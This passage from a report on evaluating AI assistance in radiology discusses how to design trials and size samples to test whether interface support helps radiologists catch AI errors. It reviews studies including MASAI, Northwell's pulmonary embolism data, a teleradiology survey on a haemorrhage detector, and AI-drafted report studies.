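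A hospital group can avoid most of this by randomly choosing which sites get the support first. The sites still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have it. All sites have to keep the same AI version throughout, because any change caused by a software update would look like an effect of the support.

### Randomising the interface in live work

A live randomised trial is the most direct way to test whether the support works. Every radiologist uses the same AI on real patients, but the extra support appears only for randomly selected patients. Both groups of patients get the usual care, so this trial is easier to justify than one that withholds the AI.

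If researchers randomise individual examinations to be read with or without the support, every radiologist works both ways, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But radiologists may learn from the support and apply the lesson to examinations they read without it. If the support is a warning, they may also take its absence as reassurance when the support is switched off. Randomising whole working days reduces this confusion, provided the screen shows whether the support is on.

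Randomising radiologists keeps the two groups cleaner. It also means that one unusually good or careless reader can distort the result.

Radiologists will know that a trial is under way, but they will probably think about it less after some weeks of ordinary work. The cases are real, and because AI errors are as rare as usual, the trial is hard to run.

### How many mammograms a trial needs

Suppose a trial aims to show that a new display raises the correction rate for AI misses from 40% to 60%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when none exists (5% significance). The number of AI misses needed in each group is then

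n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.60. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. This gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 misses per group.

In the running example, the AI misses nine cancers per 10,000 mammograms. The trial would need about 105,000 women in each group, or 210,000 altogether. For other errors the numbers are much smaller:

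| AI error | Errors per 10,000 examinations | Examinations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers on mammograms (running example) | 9 | 105,000 |
| Missed aneurysms in the Northwell silent trial | 78 | 12,000 |
| Missed haemorrhages, product A in the Stockholm head CT study | 174 | 5,400 |
| False positives on mammograms (running example) | 994 | 950 |

In a few weeks, a busy screening service could collect enough false positives to test the support, but collecting enough missed cancers might take many years. Evidence from clinical practice is therefore likely to come first for false positives, and hospitals shouldn't assume that support that helps radiologists catch those also helps them catch misses.

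These figures treat every reading as independent. If the trial randomises radiologists, readings by the same person resemble each other, and the trial needs more of them:

misses needed = 94 × [1 + (misses per reader − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar one reader's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 20 readers in each group and a ρ of 0.1, the trial would need about 160 misses per group, or eight per reader, which would require about 178,000 mammograms per group. With nine or fewer readers per group, no number of mammograms would be enough, because adding mammograms would not average out the differences between so few readers.

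Researchers also have to wait for cancers missed at screening to appear. If they counted only cancers found at screening, every AI miss in their data would be one that a radiologist had corrected, and the correction rate would be 100% with or without the support.

Most cancers that AI misses may be interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a commercial product gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but only 44.5% of interval cancers. If 10,000 women had 60 screen-detected and 18 interval cancers, about four of the screen-detected cancers and ten of the interval cancers would get less than the top score. Many of those ten may have left no visible sign on the mammogram, so even excellent support could not bring the correction rate close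 to 100%.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with an AI score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect lesions. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial.

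An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, then reported what happened to the women after screening:

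| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger than 2 cm or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

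These results are reassuring evidence that automation bias doesn't cancel the benefit of AI in screening, but they don't show that the bias was absent. The earlier calculation from the Nottingham figures suggested about three extra missed cancers per 10,000 women. If all three appeared between screening rounds, they would add about 17% to the control group's interval cancer rate. Better detection of the cancers that the AI marked could have hidden an increase of that size.

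MASAI tested AI use as a whole, because its AI and control groups differed in triage, marks and number of readers at once. It would also have been too small to test whether support helps radiologists catch AI misses. At nine misses per 10,000 women, each group of 53,000 would include about 48 misses, half of the 94 needed.

### General radiologists with an AI workflow

*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective US study, published in July 2026, that measured detection in practice by 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. The radiologists used a multi-stage AI workflow from DeepHealth. The general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience.

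With the workflow, their adjusted cancer detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations, comparable to the specialists' rate. These figures come from *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), published by DeepHealth. The text says the workflow "is associated with" better detection, a more cautious claim than the headline.

The study tested AI use as a whole, so radiologists could have missed more of the cancers the AI didn't mark even though overall detection rose. If they found 15 more marked cancers per 10,000 women but missed three more unmarked ones, the detection rate would still rise by 12 per 10,000, which is about what the study reported.

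### Disagreements about pulmonary embolism

Northwell has also published data on radiologists who could see the AI result. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) covers 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. The radiologists and Aidoc's software agreed on 97.8% of the scans, with higher agreement on negative scans (98.2%) than on positive ones (93.8%).

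AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, on the same project, adds that the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements. If that share applies to all 32,501 scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI about 715 times, and were right in about 550 of those cases and wrong in about 165.

This is one of the few estimates of wrongful overrules from routine care, and it suggests that radiologists who overrule this product are usually right. The estimate doesn't give the correction rate, which also depends on how many AI errors they accepted. If they accepted 50, they corrected 92% of the AI's errors, but if they accepted 500, they corrected only 52%, and high agreement with the AI is consistent with either rate.

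The study used only one display, so it too tested AI use as a whole. A hospital could use the same method to test the support by adding a random sample of scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, and by switching the support on for only some reading sessions.

### A haemorrhage detector in teleradiology

Teleradiologists read scans remotely for many hospitals. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 of them in a US national network. All had access to CINA, a haemorrhage detector from Avicenna.ai that overlays its findings on head CT scans. The group had earlier evaluated the tool in the same network and reported on its false positives and radiologists' accounts of their reading time.

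| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Checking false alarms costs more time than the AI is worth | 33.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
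| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I search less thoroughly after a negative AI result | 6.2% |

In their comments, the radiologists blamed calcifications, patient movement and streaks on the image for many false alarms. Some said the AI result arrived too late to use, and others asked for more precise marks. Specialists in brain imaging were more likely than other radiologists to say the false alarms outweighed the benefits (52% against 24%).

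A radiologist who trusts the AI only when it agrees with her gains very little from it, because she would dismiss correct alerts about haemorrhages she had missed. Yet almost a third of the radiologists also said that false alarms made them second-guess themselves, so the alerts seem to have influenced some who said they didn't trust them.

Only 6.2% of respondents admitted to searching less after a negative result, but the true figure is probably higher. Pesapane warns that people don't notice their own automation bias, and Del Gaizo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure behaviour. Radiologists with strong complaints may also have been more likely to respond.

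The survey covers AI use as a whole, from the users' point of view. It helps explain why support might fail in practice, since radiologists can easily ignore a warning that comes late or adds to frequent false alerts. It can't show how many AI errors the radiologists corrected.

### AI-drafted reports

Late in 2026, Aidoc announced results for First Read, an investigational product that drafts reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started as AI drafts. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the share of reports with a discrepancy that the reviewers thought likely to matter clinically:

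| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

In the article, "peer-review study" means that radiologists reviewed other radiologists' reports, not necessarily that a journal reviewed the study. Aidoc, which makes the product, released the results as preliminary. They appear to have come without a paper or funding statement, so outsiders can't judge why radiologists used First Read for some cases and not others. If they used it more often on simple scans, accounting for that would shrink the difference.

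The rates without First Read are plausible. *RADAR* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reviewing CT reports and is unrelated to the program of the same name described earlier, puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine interpretations. But experts often disagree about which errors matter. *RadMatch* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.40 between experts' counts of significant errors in CT reports, compared with 0.69 for all errors. This disagreement makes the exact percentages uncertain, but it wouldn't favour First Read if the reviewers really couldn't tell which reports it had drafted.

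Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that radiologists caught the drafts' mistakes. The final error rate would be 2.4% if 2.4% of the CT drafts had an important error and the radiologists signed every draft unread. It would also be 2.4% if 10% of the drafts had such an error and the radiologists corrected 76% of those drafts. The published result fits both cases. Aidoc itself lists automation bias among the known risks of drafted reports in an announcement about the same product (Aidoc, 2026). To measure this bias, Aidoc would have to save each original draft, have experts check it, and compare it with the signed report.

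An earlier live study at Northwestern University found smaller benefits. With AI drafts, radiologists averaged 159.8 seconds per radiograph instead of 189.2, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025). Reviewers of 800 examinations found no difference in accuracy, but a trial would need about 2,700 reports per group to reliably detect a difference as large as the one Aidoc reports for chest X-rays.

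Mosaic Clinical Technologies, another company that develops drafting software, ran its models on 237,905 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that the models would have increased detection by an average of about 40% across 50 conditions. Like the aneurysm study, this one measures what radiologists could gain if they accepted every correct finding. Mosaic describes the research as internal and ongoing.

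The First Read and Northwestern studies tested AI drafting as a whole, and Mosaic's detection figures are for the software without a radiologist. None of this work compared two ways of helping radiologists check a draft, such as showing it with and without links from each sentence to the image.

### Trials of the support itself

None of the routine-care studies above kept the AI the same and randomly varied the display. MASAI compared AI with no AI, and PRAIM let radiologists choose their viewer. Someone may have run a live trial of a reliability display, but the evidence that particular marks, explanations, error rates and warnings help radiologists catch AI errors comes from reader studies and simulations, some of which showed no benefit even under favourable conditions.

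Trials of AI-drafted reports can now get enough patients. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* states that the company's AI drafts more than 37,000 reports a day under a research protocol, and had drafted nearly 8 million by 22 October 2026. If 1% of the drafts omitted an important finding, a trial would need about 9,400 examinations per group, or 18,800 in total, which these radiologists could complete in half a day. Finding the omissions would take far longer, because experts would have to reread all the examinations without seeing the drafts.

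A single hospital could begin by testing whether the support helps radiologists catch the AI's false positives. About 950 mammograms per group would be enough if the hospital randomly assigned which examinations or sessions had the support, though confirming which women were healthy would take a year or more of follow-up. The hospital would also have to check that the support didn't lead radiologists to dismiss more of the cancers the AI had marked. At 51 such cancers per 10,000 mammograms, each group of 950 would contain only about five, so this check would have to continue long after the hospital had enough data on false positives.

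To test whether the support helps radiologists catch cancers the AI missed, the hospital could insert archived mammograms with known AI misses into the normal worklist and remove them before anyone contacts a patient. Ten radiologists could each read ten of these with the support and ten others without it, giving 100 readings per group. If each radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the 20 inserted ones would make up one in 250, which is rarer than cancer in the running example. The radiologists would have to agree to the test in advance, but they wouldn't know which examinations were part of it.
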